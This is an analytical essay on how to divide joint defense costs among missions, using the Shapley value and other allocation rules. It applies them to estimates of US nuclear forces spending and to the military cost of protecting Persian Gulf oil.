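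The core gives a range, so an analyst who wants a single figure needs another rule. Water engineers commonly use the separable costs-remaining benefits method, which grew out of the TVA's formula. It has four steps, shown here for the $100 billion force.

1. Charge each mission its incremental cost, which engineers call its separable cost. That is $10 billion for the nuclear mission and $60 billion for the conventional one, leaving $30 billion to divide.
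2. Find the most that it would be worth spending on each mission, which is either its benefit or its stand-alone cost, whichever is less. If both missions are worth at least what they would cost alone, these limits are $40 billion and $90 billion.
3. Subtract the incremental cost from each limit. The results, called the remaining benefits, are $30 billion for each mission.
4. Divide the leftover $30 billion in proportion to the remaining benefits. Each mission gets another $15 billion, so the nuclear share is $25 billion and the conventional share is $75 billion.

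The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, uses only the costs. The method adds the missions to the budget one at a time and charges each for the resulting increase in the total. If the nuclear mission comes first, it adds $40 billion and the conventional mission adds $60 billion. If the conventional mission comes first, it adds $90 billion and the nuclear mission adds $10 billion. A mission's Shapley value is its average charge over all possible orders, so the nuclear share is ($40 billion + $10 billion) ÷ 2, or $25 billion.

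The $100 billion total can also be divided in proportion to each mission's stand-alone or incremental cost. The two stand-alone costs add up to $130 billion, of which $40 billion is for the nuclear mission, so its share of the total is $30.8 billion. The two incremental costs add up to $70 billion, of which $10 billion is for the nuclear mission, so its share is $14.3 billion. The table compares these results with power's share of costs at the TVA under the same rules.

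| Rule | Nuclear share of $100 billion | Power's share of $412.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost only | 10.0 | 111.0 |
| Proportional to incremental cost | 14.3 | 241.0 |
| Separable costs-remaining benefits* | 25.0 | 196.0 |
| Shapley value | 25.0 | 194.0 |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | 30.8 | 186.1 |
| Full stand-alone cost | 40.0 | 250.1 |

*If every purpose is worth at least its stand-alone cost.

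Dividing in proportion to incremental cost assigns a small share to the nuclear mission, which relies mostly on shared equipment, and a large share to power, which needed a lot of its own equipment. So an analyst can't assume that any one proportional rule is always the cautious choice.

Two of the rules give $25 billion, but their agreement is weak evidence for that figure. The combined force saves $30 billion compared with two separate forces, and both rules split that saving equally when there are only two missions. They give slightly different results for the TVA, which had three purposes.

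The proportional split also depends on which costs the accountant assigns before dividing the rest. The accountant could first assign the $10 billion of warheads and other purely nuclear items to the nuclear mission, then divide the remaining $90 billion in proportion to how much of it each mission would need on its own, which is $30 billion for the nuclear mission and $90 billion for the conventional one. The nuclear share would then rise from $30.8 billion to $32.5 billion. If the accountant also assigned the $60 billion of purely conventional items to the conventional mission, only the shared $30 billion would remain. Each mission would need all of it, so they would split it evenly, and the nuclear share would fall to $25 billion. Under the Shapley value, the nuclear share is $25 billion in all three cases.

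But the Shapley value has a similar weakness, because it depends on how the analyst lists the purposes, even when the forces and their costs stay the same. In Young's example, the organizers of a mathematician's lecture tour could divide the airfare among the sponsors in each city or among the individual lectures, and the bills would differ. Suppose, similarly, that the conventional force defends two regions and that either region alone would require all of it. If the analyst lists the regions as separate purposes, the nuclear mission joins first in only a third of the possible orders, and its share falls from $25 billion to $20 billion. If the analyst instead keeps one conventional mission but counts deterring Russia and deterring China as separate nuclear purposes, each needing the whole nuclear force, the total nuclear share rises to $30 billion.

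### Why rules that use benefits are circular

The separable costs-remaining benefits method allocates $25 billion to the nuclear mission only if that mission is worth at least $40 billion a year. If it is worth only $20 billion, the limit in the second step falls to $20 billion and the remaining benefit falls to $10 billion. The conventional mission's remaining benefit is still $30 billion, so the nuclear mission's share of the joint cost falls from half to a quarter, and its total allocation falls to $17.5 billion.

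This dependence is manageable for a dam, because an engineer can estimate how much shippers save on freight or how much damage a flood would do. But the benefit of a nuclear force depends on how much preventing a nuclear war is worth. Anyone who attributes a budget in order to infer that value already needs an estimate of it to calculate the share.

An analyst can't get around this by guessing a benefit, calculating the share, and using that share as the next estimate of the benefit. Repeating the calculation only leads back toward the incremental cost, which the analyst knew at the start. Starting from $40 billion, the estimates fall to $25 billion, $20 billion, $17.5 billion, and $16 billion, and keep falling toward the incremental cost of $10 billion.

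The method doesn't need an exact benefit when every purpose is worth at least its stand-alone cost. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, point out that it then gives the same result as an older TVA formula that uses costs alone. But the allocation isn't new evidence of how much the country values each purpose. To attribute $25 billion to the nuclear mission, the analyst has to assume that it is worth at least $40 billion, which already implies the conclusion that the country values it at $25 billion or more.

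Ramsey pricing, a method popular with economists, has the same problem. It sets prices to cover the total cost while discouraging as little worthwhile use as possible, so the largest markups fall on the buyers who would cut back least. Young quotes the economist W. Arthur Lewis's example of a toll bridge that charges someone hurrying to a dying father much more than someone who wants to see the view. A defense ministry applying this principle would charge most of the joint cost to the mission the country is least willing to cut. To identify that mission, it would have to know how much the country values each one.

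### Whether axioms can justify a rule

A defender of cost allocation can reply that the choice among rules doesn't have to be arbitrary. One can write down the conditions that any fair rule should satisfy, called axioms, and see which rules satisfy them. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies three:

- The shares add up to exactly the total.
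- Purposes that affect costs in the same way pay the same amount.
- If a purpose's added cost to every combination falls or stays the same, its share doesn't rise.

Anyone who accepts these axioms and the list of missions and their costs must accept a nuclear share of $25 billion. The third axiom also has practical appeal, since program managers who find savings shouldn't be charged more as a result. The separable costs-remaining benefits method can violate even a much weaker condition, that nobody should pay less because the total has gone up. In a variant of the TVA example with a total cost of $515 million, Young shows that a further overrun of $3 million would have lowered the charge to power by about $170,000. Young and colleagues conclude that this widely used method may be one of the worst when judged by principles of fairness.

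I find the axiomatic case persuasive, but other reasonable axioms conflict with these. In the same $515 million variant, the Shapley value charges navigation and power a combined $380.1 million, although a system for just those two would have cost $378.8 million, so the division falls outside the core. Young also proved that with five or more participants, no rule can both choose a division in the core whenever one exists and guarantee that a rise in the cost of serving a group never lowers the share of any of its members. Tijs and Driessen compare this to Kenneth Arrow's work on social choice, which showed that a few individually attractive requirements for combining people's preferences are incompatible.

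A chapter by Biddle and Steinberg in Young's book describes a study of six diversified companies in which changing the method of allocating common costs changed the measured performance of their divisions and even the divisions' ranking. A ranking of dangers by how much a country spends on them could also change with the allocation method.

### Sharing a bill and causing an expense

A more basic objection is that a fair division may be the wrong goal. The TVA had to set electricity rates, so it needed to know how much of the dams' cost its customers should pay. Governments don't charge customers for nuclear deterrence. Someone who asks what a country spends to prevent nuclear war usually wants to know how much that purpose adds to its spending, and a fair division doesn't answer that question.

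If the government dropped the nuclear mission and kept the conventional one, it would save $10 billion, whatever the Shapley value is. Suppose the nuclear mission is worth $18 billion a year. A legislator who believed it cost $25 billion would vote to drop it, and the country would save $10 billion but lose $18 billion worth of protection. The economist George Stigler, whom Biddle and Steinberg quote, similarly called it irrational for a company to divide common costs among its products if doing so changes how much of each it makes.

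A government that deliberately keeps both missions, when it could have kept only the conventional one, shows that it considers the nuclear mission worth at least its incremental cost of $10 billion a year. If the nuclear force lowers the yearly chance of a war that would kill 100 million people by 1 in 10,000, it saves 10,000 lives a year on average, which implies a value of at least $1 million per life. Using the Shapley value would raise that minimum to $2.5 million, and using the stand-alone cost would raise it to $4 million, but the government's choice doesn't support either figure.

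The incremental cost of the nuclear mission, however, depends on which other missions the country keeps. If the country had already dropped the conventional mission, dropping the nuclear one would save $40 billion. Any estimate of incremental cost has to specify the alternative, as analysts do when they ask which forces the United States could cut if it stopped defending the Persian Gulf. Analysts estimating US nuclear spending have to make the same choice about actual bombers that serve both missions.

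Incremental costs also don't add up to the budget. In the example they come to $70 billion, and the other $30 billion pays for shared equipment, so it would be saved only if both missions were dropped. Stand-alone costs come to $130 billion because they count the shared equipment twice. Dividing the whole budget by danger, without gaps or double counting, therefore requires a convention such as the Shapley value, but deciding whether to keep one mission doesn't.

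## How much of the US defense budget pays for nuclear deterrence?

Congress requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), its nonpartisan budget agency, to estimate the cost of US nuclear forces every two years. The latest estimate, in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), is $946 billion over ten years. For fiscal year 2025, CBO put the cost at $65.9 billion, or 7.4 percent of national defense funding. The share was 3.9 percent in 2014, when most plans to replace aging weapons were at an early stage, and CBO expected it to peak at 9.1 percent in 2031.

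CBO based its figures on the March 2024 budget request, so they don't include what Congress and the Trump administration have added since. The next edition is due for the 2027 budget.

| $ billions | 2025 | 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | 17.4 | 228 |
| Land-based missiles | 9.2 | 140 |
| Bombers | 5.7 | 65 |
| Other support for long-range forces | 1.9 | 21 |
| Shorter-range weapons | 0.8 | 15 |
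| Warhead laboratories and factories | 16.7 | 193 |
| Command, communications and early warning | 14.1 | 154 |
| Allowance for cost overruns | – | 129 |
| **Total** | **65.9** | **946** |

Most of this money pays for things with little or no conventional use, such as warheads and the submarines and silos that hold long-range missiles. Excluding everything in the estimate that the Pentagon spends on bombers, fighters, command networks and warning systems leaves about $47 billion for 2025, or 5.3 percent of defense funding. It is hard to get below that figure by dividing the cost of shared equipment differently. Analysts disagree about the other $19 billion and about costs that CBO leaves out.

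### How CBO treats shared equipment

Much of that $19 billion goes to dual-use systems, which are weapons and support systems with both nuclear and conventional missions. CBO still uses the approach from its first estimate, *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2014 to 2023* (2013). CBO analysts go through the budget line by line and decide how much of each dual-use line to count as nuclear.

CBO counts 25 percent of the cost of the B-52 and the new B-21 bombers as nuclear, along with the full cost of the B-2 and of nuclear cruise missiles. It used 25 percent for the B-52 because it estimated that about a quarter of the fleet was dedicated to the nuclear mission at any given time, although every B-52 could then carry nuclear weapons. CBO based that estimate on discussions with operational personnel and on press reports that one of the Air Force's four B-52 squadrons focused on the nuclear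 mission, with aircraft and crews rotating through it. It applied the same figure to the B-21 because it assumed the Air Force would use that bomber in roughly the same way.

CBO's rule would count only 25 percent, or about $1.5 billion, of the $6.1 billion that the Department of War lists as nuclear spending on the B-21 for 2027. That percentage measures how the Air Force uses its bombers. If the Air Force would buy just as many B-21s without the nuclear mission, even that share overstates what dropping the mission would save.

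Counting the B-52 and B-21 in full would raise the ten-year cost of bombers from $65 billion to $149 billion and the total for nuclear forces to $1,040 billion. By the same arithmetic, leaving both aircraft out would lower the total to about $915 billion. How the two bombers are counted can change the total by up to $125 billion, which is less than the $190 billion by which the estimate had grown since the previous edition, CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032*. About a third of that growth came from moving the ten-year window forward by two years, and most of the rest came from higher program costs. The estimate also omits a further $34 billion increase (in 2020 dollars) in the cost of Sentinel, the next land-based missile, which the Pentagon found in 2024.

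CBO treats fighters differently. In 2013, it counted 10 percent of the personnel and operating costs of the F-16 and F-15E, to cover aircraft stationed overseas for the nuclear mission and the work of keeping planes and crews certified for it. It counted no purchase costs, because it assumed that the nuclear mission required no additional fighters. For the F-35, it included only the roughly $350 million needed to finish designing the nuclear modifications. This approach comes close to measuring what the nuclear mission adds to the budget, and applying that measure to the B-21 would assign far less than 25 percent of the bomber's cost to the mission.

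CBO counted the full cost of communications satellites designed to keep working during a nuclear war, though conventional forces also use them, and none of the cost of ordinary military communications satellites. It counted half the cost of the new missile-warning satellites in low orbit, because they can also track targets for missile defense. It split the cost of refurbishing the B61 bomb evenly between bombers and fighters. Splitting it by number of bombs might have made more sense, but those numbers are classified.

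Each of these choices is defensible, but together they make the total neither an incremental cost nor a stand-alone cost. CBO also leaves out any share of the military's general overhead, though it acknowledges that overhead could change if nuclear forces became much larger or smaller.

### Three older methods

For decades, estimates of nuclear spending usually started with Major Force Program 1, a category in the Pentagon's accounts. In the 1960s, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted to compare forces by mission, so his staff divided the defense budget into nine programs (now 11), the first of which covered strategic forces. Rumbaugh and Cohn (2012) reported in *Resolving Ambiguity*, a study for the Stimson Center think tank, that this program cost $12 billion in 2011, about 2 percent of the defense budget.

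Each item in the budget can belong to only one program, so the cost of a bomber with two missions can't be divided between them. The Pentagon also stopped managing its budget by program long ago and let the categories become outdated. Major Force Program 1 still included the B-1 bomber, which had only conventional missions by 1995. The program left out research on the next missile submarine and most of the cost of command systems, and it never covered the Department of Energy's warheads.

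Rumbaugh and Cohn describe a 2009 study in which Stephen Schwartz and Deepti Choubey used Major Force Program 1 to estimate overhead. Schwartz and Choubey calculated what fraction of the money for combat forces went to strategic forces, then attributed the same fraction of the remaining defense budget to nuclear weapons. They also included missile defense, environmental cleanup and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, for a total of $52.4 billion in 2008. That was more than four times the size of Major Force Program 1, mostly because it covered more activities.

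Rumbaugh and Cohn asked what would remain if the Pentagon's only responsibility were to operate strategic nuclear forces, which is close to asking for the stand-alone cost of those forces. They counted all the B-2s and B-52s, the full cost of buying and developing shared command systems, and a proportionate share of recruiting, training, health care and housing. They also counted the Department of Energy's work on reactors for aircraft carriers, because reactors for missile submarines alone would require most of the same facilities. The total was $31 billion a year, of which $12 billion came from Major Force Program 1, $11 billion from the rest of the Pentagon's budget and $8 billion from the Department of Energy.

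They didn't apply their question strictly. By their own account, a country that gave up conventional bombing would keep only some of its bombers, so counting all of them may overstate even the stand-alone cost. They also undercounted by leaving out the Pentagon's spending on shorter-range nuclear weapons, because its budget documents don't list it separately.

Harrison and Montgomery (2015) instead asked what costs the Pentagon could eliminate if it gave up all its nuclear missions, which is the incremental cost. In *The Cost of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research institute, they argued that this was more useful to policymakers because nobody was considering a military with only nuclear forces. Rumbaugh and Cohn had rejected this approach, partly because a narrow definition would leave out the bombers altogether, which they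 thought most people would find unsatisfying. That objection is reasonable for a description of the nuclear arsenal, but it has less force for an estimate of what the nuclear mission costs.

Harrison and Montgomery also compared their results with the other estimates over matching years.

| Estimate | Years | Total, $ billions | Harrison and Montgomery, same years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major Force Program 1 | 2016–2020 | 73 | 100 |
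| CBO, 2015 edition* | 2015–2024 | 348 | 253 |
| Rumbaugh and Cohn | 2013–2022 | 352–392 | 199 |

*Both totals in this row include an allowance for cost overruns.

Rumbaugh and Cohn's total is nearly twice Harrison and Montgomery's. CBO's is in between, as one would expect from its mixture of rules. Major Force Program 1 includes the full operating cost of the bombers but omits so much else that its total is the lowest relative to Harrison and Montgomery's.

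### Tankers and bombers

The number of refueling tankers attributed to nuclear deterrence depends on whether one counts the tankers the nuclear mission needs or those the Air Force could retire without it. Rumbaugh and Cohn estimated that a nuclear mission would need about 1.5 tankers for each nuclear-capable bomber, or 144 at the peak. The bombers would need those tankers even if the country had no conventional forces. Harrison and Montgomery counted none, because the Air Force doesn't size its tanker fleet for nuclear war and had already found the fleet too small for its conventional missions. Giving up nuclear weapons would therefore probably not have let the Air Force retire any tankers.

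The cost of the tankers also depends on which expenses the analyst includes. Rumbaugh and Cohn explain in *Resolving the Ambiguity of Nuclear Weapons Costs* that their study included only about $500 million for 2011, the cost of operating enough National Guard and reserve tankers to refuel twice every bomber assigned to the nuclear mission. Counting the whole tanker fleet, at $6 billion, would have raised their $31 billion total by about 18 percent.

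The Pentagon's estimate of the cost of nuclear forces from 2015 to 2024 included $33.1 billion for the bomber that became the B-21. Harrison and Montgomery counted $3.2 billion, although the table shows that they and the Pentagon nearly agreed on the price of the aircraft.

| $ billions, 2015–2024 | Pentagon | Harrison and Montgomery, nuclear share | Harrison and Montgomery, full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
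| New bomber | 33.1 | 3.2 | 32.0 |
| B-2 and B-52 bombers | 24.4 | 6.0 | 25.0 |
| Nuclear command and control | 34.6 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| New missile submarine | 35.2 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| New land-based missile | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Harrison and Montgomery assigned 10 percent of the cost of developing and buying the new bomber to the nuclear mission, to cover extra testing and features such as electronics that can survive the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. They cited other estimates that making the bomber nuclear-capable would add only 3 to 8 percent to its cost, or $1.0 billion to $2.6 billion on their figures. CBO's 25 percent would come to $8 billion. The nuclear share of this one program could be anything from $1 billion to $33 billion, even though everyone roughly agreed on its total cost.

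For the submarine and the land-based missile, which have no conventional mission, the estimates differ by 5 percent or less. The estimates for command and control differ because Harrison and Montgomery counted only half the cost of many shared systems and left out missile-warning satellites. They left out the satellites because missile defense would need them even if the United States had no nuclear weapons. If they were right to do so, much of the $78 billion that CBO now projects for early warning over ten years isn't an incremental cost of nuclear forces. That $78 billion is nearly as large as the $84 billion that depends on whether the B-52 and B-21 are counted in full.

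Asking an incremental question doesn't always produce a lower figure. Harrison and Montgomery counted $7.1 billion for nuclear-capable fighters, compared with the Pentagon's $2.7 billion. They applied CBO's 10 percent to the entire fleet of each type, while the Pentagon counted only the fighters at bases with a nuclear mission. The Pentagon's figure seems closer to what dropping the mission would save, since canceling nuclear training saves nothing in squadrons that don't do it.

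None of these totals shows what a partial cut would save. CBO warned in 2013 that halving the land-based missile force from 450 to 225 would probably save less than half its cost, because much of the infrastructure spending is fixed. Eliminating all the missiles would save more, but the government would have to pay to close the sites, and it would get the full savings only if it also eliminated the military positions instead of reassigning the people in them.

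Savings can also take a long time to arrive. Harrison and Montgomery estimated that removing one of the three groups of land-based missiles and delaying their replacements by five years would save $30.9 billion over 25 years, but only $1.0 billion in the first five. Dividing $65.9 billion by the number of warheads, or by an estimate of the risk removed, would therefore give an average that is a poor guide to the effect of the last dollar spent.

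### Whether the nuclear budget is the right thing to measure

All these studies estimate the cost of nuclear weapons. Someone who uses a defense budget as a benchmark for preventing catastrophe needs the cost of preventing nuclear war, which is a different amount.

In 2013, CBO expected US nuclear forces to cost $296 billion over ten years, before overruns. It separately estimated the ten-year costs of three related activities. Missile defense and a few smaller protective programs would cost $107 billion. Reducing nuclear threats abroad, which includes securing nuclear material in other countries and checking compliance with arms control treaties, would cost $34 billion. Cleaning up old weapons sites and dealing with other legacies of the Cold War would cost $74 billion.

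The benchmark should exclude the cleanup, which does nothing to prevent a war and would be necessary even if the United States disarmed. It should clearly include threat reduction, and probably missile defense, which could discourage an attack or limit the damage from one. Adding those two to the $296 billion would have increased that figure by 48 percent.

Rumbaugh and Cohn left these activities out because disarming wouldn't make them cheaper and might make them more expensive. Harrison and Montgomery similarly argue that the country might need more missile defense if it had fewer nuclear weapons to deter an attack. That is a good reason to exclude missile defense from the cost of nuclear weapons, but a budget for preventing nuclear war should include both, because they are partly substitutes if a country would buy more of one to make up for having less of the other.

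Whether to count missile defense matters more now than it did in 2013. The Pentagon puts the price of Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, at $185 billion, and CBO modeled a comparable system at nearly $1.2 trillion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Says Golden Dome Costs $185 Billion* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, but even the lower one is about twice what counting the B-52 and B-21 in full would add. Missile defense also involves joint costs. The Navy's destroyers and cruisers can shoot down ballistic missiles but have many other jobs, so CBO counted 10 percent of their cost as missile defense.

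Conventional forces are harder to account for, because the budget has no separate line for the part that helps prevent nuclear war. A nuclear war could begin as a conventional war that one side was losing, so an army that deters conventional war can also help prevent nuclear war. Rumbaugh and Cohn point out that attack submarines, which carry no nuclear weapons, might have to find an enemy's missile submarines. An analyst could argue for including part of the cost of almost any major conventional program, and the total could easily exceed the cost of the nuclear forces. That total would not show whether the spending makes nuclear war less likely.

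One could also argue for subtracting some of the $65.9 billion, because the United States relies on nuclear weapons to deter large conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones, and to protect allies that might otherwise want bigger armies or nuclear weapons of their own. This figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of spending on nuclear forces, but the amount the country spends to prevent nuclear war could be higher or lower.

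The balance between these purposes has shifted over time. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower's strategy of "massive retaliation" made nuclear deterrence the Pentagon's main mission, and the Air Force, which led that mission, received an average of 44 percent of the defense budget from 1954 to 1960. The other services responded by presenting their own programs as essential to nuclear war, partly to secure funding. An analyst relying on the services' descriptions would have attributed far more of the budget to nuclear deterrence.

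## What does it cost to defend one region?

The cost of defending one region depends even more than the cost of nuclear deterrence on how an analyst treats shared forces. If the United States gave up nuclear deterrence, it would at least save the cost of the warheads, silos and missile submarines, but very little equipment serves only one region. A carrier that patrols the Persian Gulf this year can patrol the Pacific next year, and the budget doesn't assign it to either.

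The Persian Gulf is the most studied case, because economists wanted to know how much military spending to count as a hidden cost of gasoline. *US military expenditures to protect the use of Persian Gulf oil* (Delucchi and Murphy, 2008) found that earlier estimates ranged from almost nothing to more than $1 a gallon.

### Three counts from about 1990

In 1991 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported that the Pentagon put its Gulf spending at $4.7 billion for all of 1980 to 1990, or less than $0.5 billion a year. The Pentagon included only programs that it would eliminate immediately and entirely if the United States had no interests in the Gulf. This rule excluded department-wide overhead and any program that also served another region. Programs with some connection to the Gulf cost about $300 billion over the decade, so the rule left out more than 98 percent of the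 money.

Earl Ravenal, an expert on military spending, put the cost of defending the Gulf at about $50 billion for 1992. He used Pentagon reports to estimate what percentage of the land forces was meant for the Gulf, then assigned the Gulf the same percentage of the cost of all general-purpose (roughly, conventional) forces. If a quarter of the ground troops were for the Gulf, this method would also count a quarter of the Navy's cost, whether or not the Navy divided its time that way.

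William Kaufmann and John Steinbruner estimated the cost of defending the Middle East at $64.5 billion for 1990. They divided the budget among the contingencies that the Pentagon planned for, including this one. Like Ravenal, they spread overhead and shared forces across all the missions that used them.

Ravenal's figure is more than 100 times the Pentagon's yearly average. In a short commentary, Delucchi puts peacetime defense spending at roughly $300 billion a year. At that level of spending, defending the Gulf took more than a fifth of the budget by Kaufmann and Steinbruner's estimate and less than 0.2 percent by the Pentagon's.

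### When a region would cost almost nothing

The Pentagon argued that it would need every program covering both the Gulf and other regions even if the United States had no interest in the Gulf. According to Delucchi and Murphy, that would be true only under three conditions:

- Planners sized every shared program for the largest regional threat, and the largest threat was somewhere other than the Gulf.
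- The forces had to be ready for only one regional war at a time.
- No shared program had any components specifically for the Gulf.

An invented example shows how much the first two matter. Suppose a war in Europe would take ten divisions, a war in the Gulf six and a war in Korea four. A country preparing for one war at a time needs ten divisions with or without the Gulf, so dropping the Gulf saves nothing. If it prepares for the two largest wars at once, it needs 16 divisions with the Gulf and 14 without, so dropping the Gulf saves two divisions. It saves the full six only if it prepares for all three wars at once.

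Delucchi and Murphy doubt that the three conditions held. They think it much more likely that military planners and Congress respond to every threat they perceive, which is close to preparing for all three wars at once. But the United States has also used a standard of being ready for two regional wars, which matches the middle case. Under that standard, the Pentagon's count is too low, and a count that assigns to the Gulf everything a war there would use is too high.

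*U.S. Spending on its Military Commitments to the Persian Gulf* (Gholz 2016) divides the cost of defending the Gulf into three components: avoidable future investment in forces, the extra cost of basing and training forces for the region, and the occasional cost of operations there, from shows of force to wars. It estimates the savings under two scenarios. In the first, the United States stops planning to fight in the Gulf but stays ready for two regional wars elsewhere. In the second, it also adopts a less demanding "1.5-war" strategy. The paper finds that the savings are small relative to the whole defense budget. The second scenario combines two decisions, since a country could adopt a 1.5-war strategy without leaving the Gulf.

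Ravenal accused the Pentagon of choosing its costing method to suit its audience. When it wants to justify its whole budget, or to show allies that it carries an unfair share of the burden, it states costs in full. When someone proposes a cut, it replies that dropping a unit or program would save "only the tip of its marginal costs." Both statements can be true, because full cost and incremental cost are different quantities. The complaint is fair when the department uses one where the question calls for the other. Its practice is certainly inconsistent, since it still lists all of the B-21's cost as nuclear.

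Much of the disagreement is about overhead. The Pentagon treated it as fixed, meaning it would stay the same if the Gulf mission ended. Delucchi and Murphy reply that little is fixed in the long run except senior officials' salaries and similar costs, because a smaller force needs fewer planners, offices and bases. They also expect Congress to make these cuts relatively quickly, which seems optimistic given how strongly it has resisted closing bases. Savings might be closer to the Pentagon's figure in the first year after leaving the Gulf and move closer to Ravenal's after 20 years.

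To allow for some fixed costs, Delucchi and Murphy assume that defending the Gulf cost between $30 billion and $60 billion in 1991, excluding wars. They chose the lower figure by judgment. Assumed growth of 0.5 to 1.5 percent a year brings the range to $32 billion to $73 billion in 2004. They assume growth partly because US defense spending and the value of oil imports from the Gulf moved together between 1990 and 2004. This is weak evidence, because both could have risen for unrelated reasons.

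### The expected cost of wars

A peacetime budget leaves out the cost of fighting a war. Analysts usually add this as an expected cost, the yearly chance of a war multiplied by what the war would cost. This makes most years look more expensive than they were and war years look much cheaper.

Delucchi and Murphy start with the 1991 Gulf War and the Iraq War that began in 2003. The first cost the Pentagon about $61 billion, of which allies paid back $44 billion. For the second, the government had budgeted about $300 billion by 2006, and CBO projected another $200 billion to $400 billion through 2017. Linda Bilmes and Joseph Stiglitz put the war's full economic cost at about $1 trillion, including veterans' disability payments and the cost of deaths and injuries. Delucchi and Murphy take $1 trillion for the two wars together and assume such a pair of wars happens once every 50 years. That averages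 $20 billion a year, which they widen to a range of $15 billion to $25 billion.

Both inputs could easily be different. If the same wars happened every 25 years, the average would be $40 billion a year. Counting only the budget figures above, minus allied payments, would lower the total to between $517 billion and $717 billion, or about $10 billion to $14 billion a year. The budget figures suit a study of what Congress would cut better, because the economic cost of a death is not an item in the defense budget that Congress can cut.

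Ravenal instead estimated the expected cost of future wars. He assumed that any decade had a 10 percent chance of a conventional war half as costly as Vietnam, whose cost he put at $1,050 billion, and a 0.25 percent chance of a nuclear war that would cost a quarter of national income. Delucchi and Murphy report his total as $10 billion a year, but the inputs they give come to less than $6 billion, nearly all of it from the conventional war.

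The nuclear war contributes so little because Ravenal priced it as lost income. If it killed 100 million people and each life were valued at $10 million, the same 0.25 percent chance per decade would have an expected cost of $250 billion a year, several times his estimate for the whole Gulf mission. In a footnote, Delucchi and Murphy consider an estimate that more than 600,000 Iraqis had died because of the 2003 war, and suggest that such deaths might cost about $10 billion a year. Over 50 years, 600,000 deaths average 12,000 a year, so that figure values each life at about $830,000. At $10 million each, the deaths would cost $120 billion a year.

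Adding expected war costs to peacetime costs also makes sense only for some decisions. Suppose peacetime forces cost $50 billion a year and lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion war from 4 percent to 2 percent. If the country would no longer station forces in the region or fight over it, it would save $50 billion plus $20 billion in expected war costs. If it removed the forces but would still fight when necessary, it would save $50 billion but add $20 billion in expected war costs, for a net saving of $30 billion. Delucchi and Murphy's addition fits the first case, but not a decision about how many ships to keep in the Gulf, because the country would still fight there when necessary.

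### From the Gulf to motor fuel

Delucchi and Murphy estimate that defending all US interests in the Gulf cost $47 billion to $98 billion in 2004, including wars. They narrow this to motor fuel's share in five steps, asking at each one how much spending Congress might eventually cut if a particular interest didn't exist.

| What Congress might cut if… | $ billions a year, 2004 | Assumption behind the step |
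|---|---|---|
| There were no Persian Gulf | 47–98 | Peacetime cost plus expected wars |
| The Gulf had no oil | 27–73 | 60–75% of peacetime costs and 50–75% of war costs are due to oil |
| The US neither produced nor used Gulf oil, but others did | 18–59 | 20–33% of the oil-related cost protects the world economy from price shocks |
| US companies produced Gulf oil, but the US used none | 13–47 | Producers' interests are worth 25–33% as much as consumers' |
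| US motor vehicles used no oil | 6–25 | About 43–54% of the Gulf oil used in the US goes to motor vehicles |

The final range equals about 3 to 15 cents per gallon of motor fuel. The high figure grows from about twice the low one in the first row to more than four times in the last, because each step multiplies one uncertain number by another. Delucchi and Murphy describe the analysis as more illustrative than rigorously quantitative. *U.S. Military Expenditures to Protect the Use of Persian-Gulf Oil*, their 1996 report as revised in 2006, had given a range of $3 billion to $33 billion.

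The second step has the best evidence. From the late 1970s through the 1980s, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed access to oil, regional stability and containing the Soviet Union among their main objectives in the Gulf, and in 1982 they called access to oil the most important. A draft Pentagon document from 1992 included preserving access to the region's oil in the overall objective. The Congressional Research Service disagreed, arguing that the military cared more about the Soviet Union and also about Israel. Delucchi and Murphy answer that the United States supports Israel mainly through grants, which they don't count, and that few people would worry about the Gulf's stability if it had no oil.

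Even so, experts disagree about how much spending to attribute to oil. Douglas Koplow and Aaron Martin attributed 67 percent of the cost of defending the Gulf to interests other than oil, while Ravenal thought virtually all of it was for oil. With Koplow and Martin's percentage, the $27 billion to $73 billion in the second row would become about $16 billion to $32 billion.

There is little evidence behind the later steps. Delucchi and Murphy say they have no way to estimate how much the United States would pay just to prevent a world recession, so they assume a share. For oil companies, they compare the value of the companies' interests in the region with that of US imports and assume that Congress budgets in the same proportion.

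### Whether Congress would really make the cut

Delucchi and Murphy say that their question differs from the problem of dividing a joint cost because Congress isn't trying to set a price for each region's defense. Congress is like a manufacturer that permanently loses the customers for one product and wants to know how much its costs will fall if its output of every other product stays the same.

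In principle they are right, and the difference can be large. In the example with 16 divisions for two simultaneous wars, the three wars would need 20 divisions if each had its own forces, including six for the Gulf. A proportional rule would therefore assign the Gulf 30 percent of the force, or 4.8 divisions, but dropping the Gulf would reduce the force by only two divisions.

Delucchi and Murphy's numbers, however, come largely from dividing joint costs. They take their starting range from Ravenal and from Kaufmann and Steinbruner, who allocated shared forces and overhead among missions. An allocated cost equals a saving only if the shared forces would shrink in proportion to the allocation. Delucchi and Murphy assume this is nearly true in the long run but don't measure it.

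The last step has the same problem. Cars and trucks might use half of the Gulf oil that the United States consumes, but the Navy couldn't protect the other half with half as many ships, because a patrol that keeps the Strait of Hormuz open protects every tanker that passes through. If American drivers stopped using oil while airlines, factories and other countries continued, the patrol might have to stay the same size, and the saving could be close to zero. Delucchi and Murphy say that defense costs might not be proportional to oil use, but they expect the marginal cost per gallon to be higher than the average. That could be right if higher oil revenues make the region more unstable, but it is hard to reconcile with a fleet that many users share.

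In 2010, only 9.8 percent of the oil leaving the Gulf went to the United States, compared with 20.1 percent to Japan and 14.4 percent to China, according to TIME's *A Question For the Obama Administration*. Delucchi and Murphy reject charging those countries a share of the cost, because the United States spends the money for its own reasons and would not spend less just because others benefit. By the same reasoning, they should not have divided the cost among American users by volume.

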